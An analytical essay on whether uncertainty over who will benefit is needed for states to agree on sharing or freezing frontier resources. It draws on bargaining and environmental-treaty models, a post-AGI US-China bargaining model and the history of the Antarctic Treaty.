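# Uncertainty over who will benefit as a precondition for frontier agreements

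## What the argument says and how cases can test it

In 1981 the states that govern Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty decided to negotiate rules for mining there, although nobody knew of a deposit worth mining. According to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1989), they thought an agreement was much more likely before a major discovery than after one.

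Their reasoning applies a general argument about frontiers. A frontier is a region or resource that technology is opening to use and over which nobody holds settled rights, such as the deep seabed, the Moon or an ocean that is losing its ice. States that reach a frontier together sometimes agree on a sharing regime, a set of rules that gives several or all of them access to it or part of what it yields. They sometimes agree instead on a freezing regime, which suspends their claims, or all exploitation, for a fixed term or indefinitely. According to the argument, states agree to either regime only while nobody can exploit the frontier and nobody knows who would win a contest for it. Once someone learns what the frontier is worth, or one state gains a technological lead, the likely winner loses its reason to share, and the agreement fails to form or collapses. If this is right, states have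 limited time to agree on the resources of space, and a clear lead in AI might shorten it by showing early who would win.

### Three conditions that tend to get run together

"Before anyone knows" can describe different situations. Suppose an undersea ridge lies midway between a northern state and a southern state. Surveyors have measured and priced the ore on it, but no machine can yet work at that depth. The northern state is building the only such machine, due in ten years, and both governments know this. Mining is not yet possible, but the ore's value and who will benefit are already clear.

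In one variation of this case, the northern state has its machine in the water and the southern state has none, but nobody has sampled the ridge, which may hold a fortune or bare rock. The northern state will get whatever is there, so only the value is unknown. In another variation, surveyors have priced the ore and each state has an equally good machine waiting in port. Mining could start tomorrow, but neither government can tell which of them would win a race to mine the ridge.

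Uncertainty about value means not knowing whether the resource exists, what it is worth or when anyone can exploit it. Uncertainty about the winner means not knowing which party would gain most without an agreement. The two can coincide, which is why people treat them as one thing. If two states wanted the ore on a ridge and each could reach only its own end, not knowing where the ore lay would amount to not knowing who would win. In practice, the two also occur separately. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that by the 1980s technology was no longer a decisive obstacle to exploiting Antarctica, but nobody knew whether the continent had any large deposits of oil and gas.

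The conditions also seem to affect a negotiation in different ways. While exploitation is infeasible, a state gives up nothing today by promising to abstain, whoever would benefit later. While the value is unknown, few companies or ministries have a stake to defend, so a government can concede a share with little domestic opposition. Uncertainty about who will benefit gives every party a selfish reason to want fair terms, since any of them might need them. If all of these conditions hold when states sign a treaty, the signing alone does not show which one mattered.

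### From an imagined choice to real negotiations

The idea that ignorance makes agreement easier comes from moral philosophy and economics. In papers from the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi asked what social arrangements a person would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. He answered that they would choose the arrangements with the highest average welfare, because these offer the best expected outcome. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class or talents, or even the odds of having particular ones. He concluded that they would protect the worst position in society in case it was theirs. Both used ignorance to work out what is fair. It removes everything that could make the choosers want different things, so they are almost certain to agree, and their agreement doesn't show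 what an actual group of people would sign.

Nine years before Rawls's book, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described a weaker condition that real people can be in. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), citizens choosing a constitution have to settle, for instance, how large a majority a law should need. Each citizen knows who he is but cannot foresee which side he will be on in the hundreds of votes to come, so he has reason to prefer a rule he could live with on either side. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), called this a veil of uncertainty and argued that it thickens as rules become more general and more lasting. A factory owner knows how a tax on his factory alone would affect him, but he is much less sure how he would be affected by a rule for taxing all factories over the next fifty years.

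Oran Young, a political scientist who studies how states manage shared resources, applied the idea to international regimes and seemingly contradicted himself. In a note in *International Regimes* (1980), he remarked that real actors almost never stand behind Rawls's veil. But in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), he modelled how states bargain over new institutions and derived hypotheses about when they succeed, including that uncertainty favours success.

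The statements are compatible because they concern different veils. Young distinguished the two in a note to *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), following Brennan and Buchanan. People behind the veil of ignorance do not know their own role in society. They are behind a veil of uncertainty when anything makes it hard to predict how particular arrangements will affect their interests over time. For example, Norway's negotiators always know which country they represent and how large its fleet is, but they may have no idea whether a rule about seabed minerals will have made Norway richer or poorer by 2060.

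Uncertainty of this second kind is a matter of degree and can differ between states. The state with the best survey ships may be able to predict how it will fare while the others cannot. A discovery or an invention can also remove the uncertainty, and a state can speed this up by exploring. Rawls's veil of ignorance cannot change in these ways because it exists by stipulation. A technological leader is therefore a problem for Young's kind of bargaining in particular, because the leader can predict how the rules will affect it.

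Extending the argument from citizens to states leaves a gap, though, because Buchanan's citizens are choosing the ground rules of a polity, whereas states arrive at a frontier with old claims and quarrels. After a reviewer raised the point, Alcock (2002) acknowledged in *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries* that uncertainty may have different effects in the two settings.

### Three versions of different strength

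The strongest version of the argument is that uncertainty is *necessary*, so no sharing or freezing regime forms where everybody knows who would win. A single regime would refute this if its parties knew in advance which of them would do best without it, and that party still gave up something of value. Failed negotiations don't refute the claim, even if the parties were deeply uncertain, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. The claim becomes untestable if a defender can answer every counterexample by pointing to whichever condition still held at the time (the ore was out of reach, or nobody had priced it). So one has to choose the condition before looking at the cases, and uncertainty about the winner is the natural choice because it supplies the motive for fair terms.

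A weaker claim is that uncertainty *helps*, meaning that parties agree more often, or sooner, the less they can foresee who will benefit. No single case can refute this, but a comparison of similar negotiations could, if well-informed parties agreed at least as often as uncertain ones.

Alcock has evidence of roughly this kind from fisheries. Coastal states gained authority over waters out to 200 miles in the 1970s and 1980s, and with it the power to prevent overfishing there. The results over the next two decades were dismal. Alcock attributes this largely to disputes within the coastal states over who should get what, and argues that the high uncertainty of the early years made the disputes worse. The cases (Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada) are domestic and concern industries that already depended on the fish, so they differ from negotiations between states over a frontier that nobody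 has opened. I would not apply the finding to those negotiations without qualification, but it does rule out assuming that less knowledge always makes bargaining easier.

Whether uncertainty helps states reach agreement may depend on the terms. Benshalom (2013), in *Rethinking International Distributive Justice*, argues that states avoid heavy, fixed long-term obligations when the future is uncertain, because a state whose relative position worsened would still owe the full amount. If obligations rise and fall with each state's wealth, the same uncertainty becomes a reason to sign, because the terms work as insurance.

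Timing makes the comparison harder still. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) points out that states quite often take two decades or more to agree on a regime, with Antarctica and the northern fur seal among its examples. Parties can begin such a negotiation unsure who will benefit and be well informed by the end, so anyone testing the claim has to decide when to measure their uncertainty.

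The remaining version is that signed agreements *unravel* when the uncertainty ends. An agreement unravels when it loses its force, whether the parties withdraw from it, fail to ratify it, reinterpret it or openly break it. Benshalom's invented example shows why one might expect this and why it need not happen. Two equally rich countries share a lake. Keeping it clean costs $1 million a year and is worth $1 million a year to each of them, and neither can do it alone. They sign a fifty-year agreement to split the cost equally at first and adjust the shares as their wealth changes. After twenty-five years one country's wealth has doubled and the other's has halved, so the rich country now pays $800,000 a year and the poor one $200,000.

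Benshalom thinks the rich country would probably have refused these terms if it had been certain at the outset that it would grow much faster. It becomes more tempted to leave as the remaining years become easier to predict. But leaving carries penalties, and fewer years remain in which leaving would save it money. Even at $800,000, the country is $200,000 a year better off than it would be with a dirty lake, which gives it a reason to stay that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The example shows that the end of uncertainty creates an incentive to leave, but that a country with this incentive may still stay. Because the example is invented, it is not evidence of how often countries in this position leave.

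A regime that remained effective after a large discovery, or after a leader had emerged, would count against the unravelling claim, provided that the leader kept obeying rules that went against its interests. If the claim is right, the newly revealed winner should be the one to leave. If an agreement collapses because a new government dislikes treaties, or because voters have come to care about wildlife, the end of uncertainty is probably not the cause, even if the two events happened close together.

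A treaty can stay in force on paper long after governments have stopped expecting anyone to follow it. Levy and colleagues call such arrangements "dead letter" regimes. They consider a regime to be working if clear violations remain the exception, injured parties protest by appealing to the rules, and violators do not deny the rules. These checks should detect open violations, but they are less reliable when a state reinterprets a rule to suit itself, because it usually continues to affirm the rule.

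### Why surviving treaties are a biased sample

A survey of the frontier treaties now in force, and of what the parties knew when they signed, could refute the claim that uncertainty is necessary, since one treaty with a known winner is enough. It would show very little about whether uncertainty helps, because it leaves out the frontiers where states failed to agree. Suppose that forty frontiers have opened, thirty with the winner unknown and ten with the winner obvious, and that states reached agreement on a fifth of each group. Uncertainty makes no difference in this example, but six of the eight treaties come from uncertain frontiers, so someone who looked only at the treaties might conclude that it helps.

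Survival then filters the sample a second time. If agreements do unravel when uncertainty ends, the sample no longer includes the ones that unravelled, and those left are mostly on frontiers that are still out of reach or not worth exploiting. They look sturdy because nobody has yet wanted to do what they forbid.

A fairer test has to include negotiations that ended without a text, conventions that too few states ratified, and frontiers where one state took what it wanted without negotiating. Levy and colleagues also hold that a theory must explain why some regimes fail to form, and they ask separately whether regimes persist once the circumstances that produced them have changed. But failures are less well documented than treaties. In a preface to their survey, David Victor, who co-led the research project behind it, wrote that tests until then had rested on single cases or small samples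 and had left other variables uncontrolled. Frontiers open too rarely for a count of cases to settle much. Researchers can learn more from the order of events within each case: what each government knew when it signed, when that changed, and what the state that had pulled ahead did next.

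## How not knowing the winner can help or hinder a bargain

What a government knew when it signed an agreement matters only if knowing more would have changed the terms it wanted. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives one reason why it might. In its small model, the United States and China are on the eve of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly accelerate AI progress. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else, and will take almost all future resources. Both governments know this and agree on each side's odds of winning.

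The winner ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Each power values resources logarithmically, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With logarithms to base 10, the winner's 10,000 units are worth 4 and the loser's single unit is worth 0. If one power wins with probability p, the contest is worth 4p to it on average, and 4(1 − p) to its rival.

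Converting these values back into units gives each party's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that it values as highly as the gamble. This is 10^(4p) units for the first power and 10^(4(1−p)) for the rival. At even odds, both equal 10², or 100 units. So a power facing a coin toss between 10,000 units and 1 would trade it for any guaranteed amount above 100, although the toss yields about 5,000 on average.

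If each side needs only 100 units, 9,800 of the 10,000 remain for them to divide. This remainder is the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each party has received the least it would accept instead of no deal:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the rival accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
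| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

As one side pulls ahead, a deal remains possible but becomes lopsided. The favourite accepts an even split only while 10^(4p) is no more than 5,000, where p is its chance of winning, so p can be at most about 0.925. On these assumptions, a power with a 90% chance of winning would still accept half, so modest doubt about the winner is enough for equal terms.

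The whole surplus in this model is an insurance gain, the benefit of exchanging a risky chance at everything for a sure share. The deal adds no resources and only removes the risk of ending up with 1 unit. Once the winner knows it will win, it no longer faces that risk.

### What news does to the surplus

Suppose the odds are even today, and a test next year will move one side's chance of winning to either 0.9 or 0.1, with both results equally likely. The average of the two must still be 0.5, because if both governments expected the test to favour one side, they would already have adjusted their estimates. But the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever way the test goes.

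News also lowers the surplus on average when one side is already ahead. At a chance of 0.8, the surplus is 8,409 units. If news moves the chance to 0.7, the surplus rises to 9,353, and if news moves it to 0.9, the surplus falls to 6,016. The average of the two is 7,685, which is below 8,409. This happens because the surplus curve is concave, so a step towards even odds adds less than an equal step away from them removes. Forethought concludes that waiting never increases the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds.

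Although the surplus is smaller after the test, the two powers still have 10,000 units to divide if they reach a deal. Splitting the surplus equally at that point would give the favourite about 6,989 units and the other side 3,011. Before the test, an even chance of either share is worth about 4,590 sure units to each side, compared with 5,000 from signing now. Waiting for the test therefore leaves each side only about 410 units worse off, provided that they sign afterwards. If they wait until the winner is certain, they can no longer reach a deal, and each has in effect chosen the gamble that was worth 100.

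The favourite may still want to wait. If the two powers always split the surplus equally, a power whose chance of winning is 0.8 and will soon be 0.7 or 0.9 gets 5,789 units by signing today, while waiting is worth the equivalent of 6,091. Its rival gets 4,211 today and the equivalent of 3,759 by waiting, so the rival prefers to sign today. If the rival conceded enough to make the split 6,100 to 3,900, both would do better by signing today than by waiting. Forethought relies on this kind of concession when it argues that both sides should prefer to deal early. The concession requires the two powers to agree on the present odds and on how news might change those odds.

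Economists have long known that news can do this kind of harm. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who each hold 100 units of corn now and will receive 200 units next year with probability 0.6, or 80 with probability 0.4. If everyone learns in advance which it will be, prices change at once, but nobody can gain by trading, so their expected utility is 9.537 with or without the news. If only one person learns it, they can trade with the others before prices move, which raises their expected utility to 10.210, or to 10.883 if they also speculate on the coming price change. Each person therefore has a reason to spend money on advance knowledge that brings the community no gain.

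Public news is useless but harmless in this example because everyone's fortunes rise and fall together, so they have nothing to insure. News does harm when fortunes diverge. In another of Forethought's examples, two parties know that one of them will have 100 units and the other 25, with even odds, and each values resources by their square root. Without a deal, each has an expected value of 7.5. If they agree beforehand to split the total equally, each gets 62.5 units, worth 7.91. But if the news comes before they sign, the lucky party declines, and the expected value falls back to 7.5. Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect.

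The loss of insurance has to be weighed against the benefits of knowing the outcome early. Hirshleifer also considered people who can each invest one unit of corn, and who must choose in advance whether it will yield 2.5 units in a good year or 2.5 units in a bad one. If everyone learns beforehand which kind of year is coming, they all benefit, because they can choose the investment that will produce corn. A geological survey of a frontier can both help and hinder. Companies learn where to dig, which is useful to all, but governments may also learn which of them would win, which removes the gain from insurance. A government that suspects it is ahead also has reason to survey quietly, since the knowledge is most useful to it while the others lack it.

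### How much depends on the fear of losing

The surplus in Forethought's model is so large because both powers care far more about avoiding ending up with 1 unit than about having 10,000 units instead of 5,000. Changing the assumptions shows how much the surplus depends on this preference. The remaining figures in this discussion of the model are new calculations using the same formulas, not Forethought's results.

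If both powers value resources linearly, so that 10,000 units are worth exactly twice as much as 5,000, each values the contest at its average yield, which is 10,000p + (1 − p) for one side and 10,000(1 − p) + p for the other. These amounts always add up to 10,001, the total that the winner and loser would hold without a deal. A treaty therefore no longer offers an insurance gain at any odds, and neither side has a reason to prefer it to the contest. In an intermediate case, where both value resources by their square root, the surplus at even odds is about 4,900 units, half the original figure, and the favourite refuses an even split once its chance of winning passes 0.70.

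The size of the frontier matters as much as the attitude to risk, because a state that is cautious about its survival can be almost indifferent to risk over a small prize. The loser in Forethought's case gives up nearly everything, whereas a state that loses a contest over a stretch of seabed still has its home economy. Suppose two states each own 1,000 units at home, compete for a frontier worth 100, and value resources logarithmically as before. At even odds, each would accept a sure total of about 1,048.8 units instead of competing. Their home resources and the frontier add up to 2,100 units, so the surplus is 2.4 units, or about 2 per cent of the frontier's value. In Forethought's case, the surplus was 98 per cent of the total.

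So I doubt that insurance alone explains many agreements among rich states, unless their governments saw losing the frontier as far worse than its price would suggest.

They may also want an agreement to avoid the losses from the contest. If racing destroys 2,000 of the 10,000 units in the example of the two powers that value resources linearly, the winner gets 8,000 and the loser still gets 1. Their demands then add up to 8,001, which leaves a surplus of 1,999 units at every value of p, including 1. This avoided-cost gain, the benefit of not fighting, racing or depleting the resource, doesn't require any uncertainty about the winner. In the small frontier above, a race that wasted only 5 of the 100 units would give the two states more reason to agree than their wish for insurance does.

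The acceptable shares differ, though. If avoiding a contest saves 2,000 units, a party that values every unit equally accepts an even split only while its chance of winning is below about 0.62, and a certain winner demands at least 8,000 units. The terms of a treaty are therefore evidence of why the parties signed it. Avoided costs are enough to explain why the party everyone expected to win signed if it received at least what it would have kept after a costly contest. If it accepted much less, it must have had another reason to sign.

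All of this assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, which rivals often don't. Suppose each power in the original model puts its own chance of winning at 0.95. Each then demands about 6,310 units. Their demands total 12,619 units, but only 10,000 exist, so no split satisfies both. Neither government feels uncertain enough to want insurance, even though an outside observer might think either side could win.

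Powers as afraid of losing as the ones Forethought describes can still reach a deal despite this mutual overconfidence, as long as neither puts its own chance of winning above 0.925. Two linear valuers with no racing costs cannot agree once both put their own chance above 0.5, and a racing cost of 2,000 units raises that limit only to about 0.62. The important fact in a historical case is therefore what each government believed about its own prospects.

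Information that shows who is ahead can make a bargain possible when both parties wrongly think they know who will win, although it can destroy one between parties who recognize their uncertainty. If a public trial persuaded both overconfident powers that the first had a 0.7 chance and the second 0.3, a surplus of 9,353 units would appear where no deal had been possible.

### Why signing is easier than keeping

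An agreement signed under uncertainty may not hold once the winner is known. Suppose the two powers agree to an even split while each has an even chance of winning, and a few years later it becomes clear that the first can take everything. Keeping the agreement gives it 5,000 units and breaking it gives it 10,000. It no longer needs the insurance that made the agreement attractive, because it did not lose. Holding it to the terms would take a penalty worth at least 5,000 units. Forethought doubts that sanctions or a damaged reputation would outweigh a decisive strategic advantage, and looks to other means, such as AI systems that enforce the terms.

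Once the winner is known, it may want to back out of the agreement, just as a homeowner who has had no fire would like the premium back. Courts and insurers do not allow the homeowner to do this, but states at a frontier have no such court. They therefore need terms that the eventual winner would rather keep than break.

Avoiding the costs of a fight can give the winner a reason to keep an agreement. If taking everything would destroy 2,000 units even after the winner is known, the winner would get only 8,000 by breaking the agreement. The two powers could instead sign a contract that gives 8,000 units to whichever turns out stronger and 2,000 to the other. The stronger side would gain nothing by fighting, and the weaker side would have 2,000 units instead of 1. Before the outcome is known, at even odds and with Forethought's logarithmic values, this contract is worth as much to each party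 as 4,000 guaranteed units, compared with 5,000 for the even split and about 89 for racing. The parties give up a fifth of the even split's value to remove the motive to defect.

Benshalom's lake agreement, which sets each country's share of the costs according to its wealth, has a somewhat similar design. It works only if the powers have not yet borne the costs of competing, because a power that already has will consider only the further cost of seizing the prize.

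In other situations the parties can create the uncertainty themselves and still keep their word when it ends. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, model the veil of uncertainty as a rule that assigns actions to identical countries after a random signal. In one of their games, two countries each decide whether to help pay for something that both would use. If only one pays, it has a net gain of 1 and the other gains 3. If both pay, each gains 2, and if neither pays, each gains nothing. If each country decides by its own coin toss, each gains 1.5 on average, because a quarter of the time neither pays.

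A single toss to choose the payer would raise the average to 2. As long as the other country doesn't pay, the country that loses the toss gets 1 by paying and nothing by refusing, so it still pays. Losing may disappoint it, but doesn't give it a better option. In Forethought's contest, by contrast, the winner could take everything once the result is known.

States can also make signing easier by leaving themselves room to adjust later. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) brought together eight case studies of how states and other actors design international institutions. Five of the studies examined whether agreements become more flexible when the parties are unsure about the consequences of cooperating, and all five found support for this idea. In a frontier agreement, a review clause or a right to withdraw may persuade an uncertain government to sign, but may later give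 the winner a lawful way out of it.

### Why a lasting deal can be harder to reach

Parties that expect to keep an agreement for a long time have more reason to argue about its terms. The political scientist James Fearon made this case in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). He was arguing against a common view among scholars of cooperation that states which care about the future cooperate more easily, because each can threaten to punish cheating later. Fearon accepts that the threat helps states enforce an agreement. But they first have to choose among several possible agreements, and caring about the future can make them more stubborn at that stage.

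In his model, two states can choose between only two deals. The first state gets a share x under the deal it prefers and a smaller share y under the other, and the second state gets the rest. While they argue, each pays a cost for going without cooperation, c₁ for the first state and c₂ for the second. Each also discounts future benefits at a yearly rate r, so a low r means that it cares a lot about later years. Either state can end the argument by giving in. If neither gives in immediately, the expected delay is

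(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

With x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent the expected delay is two years, and at 2 per cent it is five. A patient state loses little by conceding next year instead of today, and if it got the better deal, it would benefit from it for decades.

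This can happen only if the two deals are also enforceable. If the states expected each other to cheat, they would have nothing worth holding out for. Fearon infers that scholars mostly observe negotiations in which the parties already thought enforcement possible, which makes quarrels over terms look like the main obstacle. In one of his trade examples, the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out in 1967. He warns that complexity, scientific disagreement and domestic politics can also delay negotiations.

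Fearon's model appears to contradict Brennan and Buchanan, who thought that people would agree more easily on rules that last longer. But the states in his model know which deal favours them, so they gain more by holding out for it if it will last longer. Citizens behind Brennan and Buchanan's veil have no such reason to hold out, because they don't know which rules would favour them. A permanent regime should therefore be easiest to agree on when the parties don't know who would gain from each version of it. If they do know, a shorter term may be easier to agree on, and Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperating will last for a limited time.

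He also considers states that are unsure how much the other side suffers while there is no agreement. Holding out then becomes a way for a state to show that it can wait, so this uncertainty can obstruct a bargain even while uncertainty about the winner makes both sides want one. The expected delay again grows as the discount rate falls.

The delays in Fearon's model depend on the states having only two deals to choose from. If the states can propose any division and know each other's costs, bargaining models usually predict that they will agree at once. If they don't know each other's costs, the models allow both quick agreement and long standoffs. The formula is best read as an account of how patience can cause delay, not as a forecast for any particular treaty.

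### When several countries have to join

With more than two countries, each can hope that the others will sign and do the work. Uncertainty can therefore also affect whether countries join, which economists have studied mostly for pollution. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argued that countries form coalitions more easily when they are similar, and that they are more similar before they learn how pollution will affect each of them. They concluded that better scientific information could leave the world worse off.

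Their model has three countries with equal costs of cutting pollution but different benefits. The total benefit is fixed, but which country benefits most is uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo's *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, a later paper with the same main title, extended the model to any number of countries, and its formula allows a short worked example.

In this example, the three countries gain 1, 2 and 3 respectively from every unit of pollution that anyone cuts, and each bears a cost equal to half the square of its own cut. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, for a total of 18, and their net gains are 0, 18 and 36. The country with the smallest benefit would do better to leave, because the other two would then cut 5 units each, it would cut 1, and its net gain would rise from 0 to 10.5. The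 remaining pair would then break up too, because the middle country gets 9.5 in the pair and 10 on its own. With no treaty, the three countries have a combined net gain of 29, compared with 54 if all three join.

Now suppose the countries must decide whether to join before they learn which of the three positions each will hold. Each has an equal chance of any position, so joining is worth 18 on average. Staying out while the other two join is worth 17, so all three join.

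The countries in the model join because none of them yet knows that it is the one that should free-ride. Insurance is not their motive, since they are indifferent to risk, like the linear valuers above. Uncertainty about who gains can thus help a group even where it does not help the two powers in Forethought's contest.

However, the country with the smallest benefit will regret joining once it learns its position, because it gets 0 under the treaty and would get 10.5 by leaving. It remains a member because the model has no option to leave. In the example, uncertainty therefore helps get the treaty signed, but the treaty will be kept only if something holds that country to it.

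Money could do this. The three countries would need 10.5, 18 and 22.5 to be as well off as each would be by leaving, which comes to 51, and the treaty yields 54. If the others pay the country with the smallest benefit at least 10.5, all three will stay even though they know everything. Finus and Pintassilgo compared such side payments with other versions of the model, and the results differ a good deal:

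| What the countries are unsure of | Side payments | Members if they never learn | Members if they learn before joining | Effect of learning before joining on the combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most | No | 3 | None with 3 countries, 2 with more | Lowers it |
| Who benefits most | Yes | 3 | 3, or more with at least 9 countries | None with 3 countries, lowers it with 4 to 9, raises it with 10 or more |
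| How large the benefit is for everyone | No | 3 | 3 | Raises it |
| Who has the highest costs | No | 3 | 2 | Lowers it with 3 to 7 countries, raises it with 8 or more |
| Who has the highest costs | Yes | 3 | 3 | Raises it |

Learning helps countries choose the right amount to cut, without dividing them, when they are unsure only of how large the benefit is for everyone. If they are unsure who benefits, learning divides them unless they can pay each other. In a large group with side payments, differences between countries help because they leave more waste for cooperation to remove.

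The effect on membership is also smaller than the three-country example suggests. With a hundred countries, not knowing who benefits raises the number of signatories from two to three. The effect also doesn't appear in every version of the model. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also extended Na and Shin's model to more countries and found no significant difference between negotiating before learning and negotiating after.

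Models of uncertainty about a shared danger also give conflicting results. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, distinguished uncertainty that affects all countries alike from uncertainty about how costs and benefits are divided among them. In the version he published in 2007, the benefit of cutting pollution is either high for every country or low for every country. According to *The stability likelihood of an international climate agreement*, Kolstad and Alistair Ulph proved that learning which is true produces a larger treaty but lowers global welfare. Finus and Pintassilgo found that learning leaves membership unchanged and raises welfare. One difference is that the cost of cutting pollution rises in a straight line in Kolstad's model, so countries cut either everything or nothing, while in Finus and Pintassilgo's it rises ever more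 steeply.

Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, study pollution damage that may suddenly shift to a different level, where the danger depends on what the countries do. They find that this uncertainty may increase participation, and that full cooperation is possible only when it is present. The countries cooperate because they share a threat, not because they don't know who will gain.

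The effect of uncertainty about a shared danger depends on what is uncertain. In a laboratory experiment that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, groups of players could contribute to a common effort to avert a catastrophe, which struck all of them if their contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold generally cooperated, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. When they knew only the range in which the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. Players who know the threshold can see that a missing contribution may bring on the catastrophe, while those who know only the range can hope that giving a little less will still be enough.

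The players all faced the same loss, so the experiment does not test whether people agree more readily before they know who will gain. It is relevant to frontiers with a living resource, such as a shared fish stock. States may all want the stock to survive and still overfish it if nobody knows how large a catch it can sustain.

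## Antarctica: the 1959 freeze, the failed minerals convention and the mining ban

Largely the same governments signed a treaty on Antarctica in 1959, adopted a mining convention in 1988 that never took effect, and agreed to ban mining there in 1991. No one knew of a deposit worth mining at any of these dates, so ignorance of the continent's value cannot by itself explain why the results differed so much.

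### What the treaty froze

By 1943, seven states had claimed parts of Antarctica: the United Kingdom, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina. Prospect's *A Cold War era treaty has kept Antarctica safe* traces the first claims, beginning with Britain's in 1908, to the hope of taxing commercial whaling. Whales were a known resource within reach of existing ships, and states claimed the coasts instead of sharing them. This fits the argument that frontier agreements depend on uncertainty over who will benefit.

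The claims of Britain, Chile and Argentina overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, one sector of West Antarctica is unclaimed, and only five of the seven claimant states recognize each other's claims. The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims, and each maintained that its own exploration entitled it to make a claim later.

Running a weather station in Antarctica could also support a state's claim to territory there. Argentina based its claim partly on the station it had run on Laurie Island since 1904, and Norway relied on the early activity of its whaling captains. A new hut might strengthen a state's claim, so its rivals had a reason to build huts too.

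Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) removed that reason. A state that signs keeps any claim, or basis for a claim, that it already has. Nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its position or weaken anyone else's, and it may not make a new claim or enlarge an old one. This suspends the dispute without settling it. None of the seven claimant states has renounced its claim, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*.

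The twelve signatories were the states whose scientists had worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a coordinated research programme. They also agreed to keep military activity off the continent, exchange their scientific results and open every station to inspection. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counted 56 parties, but only the consultative parties, 29 by NTI's count, take decisions. These are the original twelve and the later members that do substantial research in Antarctica.

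The treaty's nuclear provisions did not depend on ignorance about who would lose, because the southern states knew they were closest to any fallout. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, Phleger reported to Washington in November 1959 on a joint Australian and Argentine proposal to allow non-military nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. Argentina, Chile and the Soviet Union preferred a total ban, and New Zealand ranked a total ban first among four options. The treaty as signed prohibits nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

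### What it left out, and the thirty-year clause

The negotiators left out minerals. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they saw no pressing need for mining rules and understood how hard it would be to reach a wider agreement. Mining rules would have raised the question, which Article IV avoids, of who may license a mine on land that Australia claims and the United States regards as unowned. The treaty also left rights on the high seas unchanged, so it did not restrict whaling, the main Antarctic industry at the time. The 1959 agreement therefore froze claims and military activity, but it provides little evidence of whether states will share a resource.

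Forethought nevertheless connects the treaty to resources. Article XII allows any consultative party to call a review conference from 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force. Forethought suggests that the signatories included this clause partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and that the clause arguably made the treaty feasible.

This is plausible, since parties who are unsure about the consequences of an agreement often want room to adjust it. But the evidence for a link with resources is weak. The treaty contained no rules on minerals for a conference to review. The US State Department's *Index* to its diplomatic papers of the period lists economic exploitation and the duration of the arrangements as separate subjects, with no page in common. The entries on exploitation come from the earlier papers, while those on duration are concentrated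 around the time of the conference. This is only slight evidence against Forethought's explanation, because an index shows where a subject came up, not why delegates cared about it. Reluctance to suspend a sovereignty dispute for ever would explain the clause just as well.

Contemporaries were unsure how long the freeze was meant to last. The Press Association reported a treaty "for all time", while TIME's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* described "a temporary freeze on the political status quo". The treaty has no expiry date, but Beck found in *Fifty years on* that two diplomats who had helped to negotiate it later wrote that it would last for thirty years or expire in 1991.

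The clause did give parties a way to leave the treaty. A majority at the review conference could approve an amendment, but every consultative party would have to ratify it. If they failed to do so within two years, any party could give notice and withdraw. No one tried this in 1991. The consultative parties marked the anniversary with a declaration celebrating the treaty.

### Whether anyone could see the winner in 1959

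The United States had a wide lead in Antarctica. Its expedition of 1946–47 took 13 ships and 4,700 servicemen. By the time of the Geophysical Year it had established a basis for claiming 80 per cent of the continent, in an area that overlapped all seven existing claims. It occupied the South Pole, where six of the claims meet, and could fly to any point in Antarctica. If the contest had been about who could reach and supply the most territory, the United States would clearly have won.

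The United States proposed the treaty. In 1948 it had suggested governing Antarctica jointly with the claimants, which would have involved announcing its own claim, but only two of them showed slight interest. By 1956 it had dropped the idea of making a claim. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, saw no way to push the Soviet Union out of Antarctica without force, and he worried about the military uses others might find for the continent over the next twenty years or more. The United States could not turn its lead in Antarctica into exclusive control by any means it was willing to use.

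John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, gave a similar account of the other signatories. In a passage that Beck quotes, he named "fear of chaos" over the claims as a principal reason for the treaty and denied that the negotiators were altruistic. They gained little, he wrote, but "what they all variously stood to lose without it made the exercise worthwhile". On this account, they signed to avoid losses, a motive that does not depend on anyone not knowing who is ahead.

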